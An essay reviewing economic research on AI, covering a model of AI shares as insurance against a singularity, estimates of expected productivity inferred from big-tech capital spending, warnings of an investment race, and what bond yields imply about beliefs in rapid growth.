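An AI company's dividends might grow much faster than the economy, so its shares could rise even if the overall market did not. Chen (2026) argues in *Hedging the Singularity* that investors might pay extra for such shares because they fear AI.

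In Chen's model, each year brings a small chance of a "singularity" that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it. Her consumption falls by a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). With the model's risk aversion of 4, an extra dollar is then worth 3.2 times as much to her. AI companies' dividends more than triple in the same event, while other companies' dividends rise by only 20%. AI shares therefore work like insurance, so she will pay more for them.

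| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares, price as a multiple of dividends | Other shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a fifth of singularities causing extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

Nearly all of this comes from the investor's fear of losing her share of the economy. If the yearly chance of a singularity were 1% and AI dividends still more than tripled, but she kept her full share, she would be 50% richer after the singularity and a dollar would be worth a fifth as much to her. By Chen's formula, AI shares would trade at about 9.1 times dividends, slightly less than the 9.5 times if a singularity were impossible.

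A 1% annual chance of a singularity adds up to only about 10% over a decade, so AI shares could cost twice as much as others, relative to dividends, even when investors think a singularity within ten years is unlikely. The risk of extinction narrows the gap, because investors who don't survive can't benefit from the insurance that AI shares provide.

The argument requires that investors can't buy assets that would protect them better, such as founders' stakes and shares in private AI companies. If they could, most of the extra price would disappear. Chen had AI agents write nearly all of the paper from a short outline. He says in the preface that one proposition, about when people would want to block AI, is wrong as stated, but the share-price results don't depend on that proposition.

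If AI shares act as insurance against a singularity, they should return less than other shares in years without one. With the 1% figures above, they would return 5.8% in such a year and other shares 9.7%. So far the opposite has happened. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* ranks companies by how closely their shares move with growth in the use of AI models. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the most exposed fifth beat the least exposed fifth by 0.6% a week, or about 31% a year.

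This doesn't refute Chen, because growing fear would also push AI shares up. If investors raised their estimate of the yearly chance from 0.5% to 1%, AI shares would gain 71% and others 20%. Investors may also have learned during those two years which companies AI would help. A study of average returns over so short a period can't separate these explanations.

### From capital spending to expected growth

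The companies' own spending is a different kind of evidence. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) starts from the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which was $380 billion in 2025 and is forecast to roughly double in 2026.

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending, $ billions | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |
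| As a share of US output | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

Wachter and Wachter estimated the 2027 figure themselves because no company has given formal guidance for that year. The totals also include things like Amazon's warehouses.

They reason that managers wouldn't spend this much unless they expected to earn it back. They assume that AI hardware loses a quarter of its value each year, so spending of $155 billion in 2022 would just maintain a stock worth $620 billion. Planned spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, enough to replace what wears out and raise the stock to about $1,670 billion, or 2.7 times its old size. In their model the most profitable amount of capital is proportional to productivity, so managers must believe that productivity in the AI sector has also risen 2.7-fold. If spending in 2027 merely matched 2026, the increase would be 2.4-fold.

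That one jump would add only about 5% to US output by 2030, because the AI sector started at about 3% of the economy. The larger gains come from Wachter and Wachter's assumption of a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | Extra US output by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 5% | 8% |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 20% | 19% |
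| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 58% | 39% |

The average gain is about 26% if the chance of a jump in each year is 50%, and about 8.5% if it is 10%. The spending figures don't determine which probability is right. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they cite the wide range of dates from Metaculus and AI researchers in support. Their scenarios therefore can't serve as an independent check on those forecasts.

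For the years after 2030, they use share prices. In May 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, traded at 94 times its dividends, a yield of 1.06%. Adding an assumed extra return of 5% on shares to the real yield on long-term government bonds gives a discount rate of about 8%, so dividends must grow by about 7% a year to justify the price. A 4% chance each year of a 2.7-fold jump produces that growth on average. Their headline figure of 7% long-run growth comes from this calculation.

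The estimate depends heavily on the assumed extra return. At 3% instead of 5%, dividends would need to grow by about 4.6% a year, and the yearly chance of a jump would be under 3%. The method also attributes all the growth to AI, although companies raised their dividends before AI.

The same index provides a rough test of Maresca's model of fearful workers. With the model's near-zero safe rate, 11% growth and equity premium of over 20%, shares would trade at about 11 times dividends if dividends grew as fast as the economy. The index trades at 94 times dividends, so investors either don't hold the beliefs in that model or expect dividends to grow much faster than the economy.

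Even Wachter and Wachter's own assumptions produce a very wide range of outcomes. In 44% of their simulated futures, no further jump happens between 2030 and 2050. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30% to output by 2050, but less than 5% in a tenth of the simulations and more than 58% in another tenth. In the singularity scenario, the average is 231%.

### Whose beliefs the spending measures

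The managers of five companies would have to expect the 2.7-fold jump for their spending to be sensible. The jump concerns demand over the next few years for AI that already exists. Wachter and Wachter assume that investors require a 15% return. Because a quarter of the hardware also wears out each year, every dollar of it must bring in about 40 cents a year after running costs. For $1,670 billion of hardware, that is roughly $670 billion a year. This is a bold forecast, given that OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $100 billion in July 2026. But better advertising, cloud services and coding tools could bring in that much without AGI.

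Wachter and Wachter also compare their scenarios with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by about 2028. If that meant 300 million extra workers, each producing as much as a typical office worker, it would add $52 trillion a year to output. The AI sector would have to be 22 times as large as they expect it to be at the end of 2027, which would take about three more jumps. Managers don't need to believe anything like this to spend on the present scale. The singularity scenario adds only about 8% a year to growth up to 2030, well below 30%.

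### A race or a mistake

Managers might spend too much even if they understand AI well. According to Fortune (2026), the Bank for International Settlements warned in its annual report that companies were over-committing because each believed only a few would dominate the market. Each company may build data centres to win its rivals' customers, and together they may build more than customers will pay for.

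*The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the same bank, models this as a contest for a few dominant positions. It estimates that the companies are investing about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times if lower prices would do little to increase demand. By Wachter and Wachter's formula, if only two thirds of the planned spending made sense for the sector as a whole, the jump in productivity would be 1.9-fold and would add about 3% to output. If only a third did, the jump would be 1.2-fold and would add about half a percent.

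Wachter and Wachter repeated their calculation for each company, assuming it expected to be the only survivor, and found jumps ranging from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. They take this as a sign that the spending reflects real optimism about AI. But a company that hopes to take its rivals' customers could expect its own sales to triple while the sector's sales barely grow. They also note that managers can be too cautious, and that a monopolist would invest less than a competitive industry would.

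The whole industry could also be wrong about demand, as telephone companies were when they laid too much fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Investment in that boom peaked at about 1.5% of US output, and the five companies' investment should pass 2% this year. Railways are a more encouraging precedent. Americans eventually abandoned about 63% of their peak track mileage, but only decades after the railways had helped make them much richer. In Caballero's model, too, the capital remains after the optimism behind the investment fades. If the AI investment proves mistaken, much less would remain, because at Wachter and Wachter's depreciation rate the hardware would keep only about a third of its value after four years.

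Lenders seem less enthusiastic than shareholders. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, finds that AI companies' shares are priced far more optimistically than their debt, just as the companies need to borrow more. Both groups could still have the same expectations about AI. A lender cares mainly about the chance of failure, because she gets back at most what the company promised, however well it does. A shareholder may be willing to pay for a small chance of an enormous profit.

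### Managers and bondholders

The managers' spending suggests much more optimism about AI than bond yields do, but Wachter and Wachter's model can accommodate both. It allows σ and risk aversion to differ, setting σ to 1 and risk aversion to 3. In the extreme case where the AI sector has become the whole economy, the chance of further jumps adds about 3.7 percentage points a year to expected growth. The safe interest rate rises by only half a point, because precautionary saving holds it down, while the extra return on shares rises by about three points. In the moderate scenario, the safe rate rises by about 0.2 points and the extra return on shares hardly changes.

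Changes this small would be impossible to detect within the rise in the thirty-year real yield since 2022. An investor could therefore share the managers' view of AI and still accept today's yields. Those yields still count against the belief that 30% growth is both near and likely, because in most models that belief would raise them. The companies' spending doesn't support that belief either.

Managers know more than bondholders about what AI can do and what customers will pay for it. They also have more reason to be optimistic, because a company that stops building may lose its place in the market. Managers are looking at a shorter period as well, since a server bought in 2027 has to pay for itself by about 2031, whereas the value of a thirty-year bond depends on what money will be worth in the 2050s.

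Managers' beliefs will be much easier to check, although a fall in spending wouldn't prove them wrong. In Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario, AI is as productive as managers think but there is no further jump, and spending settles at $441 billion a year, less than half the 2027 estimate.
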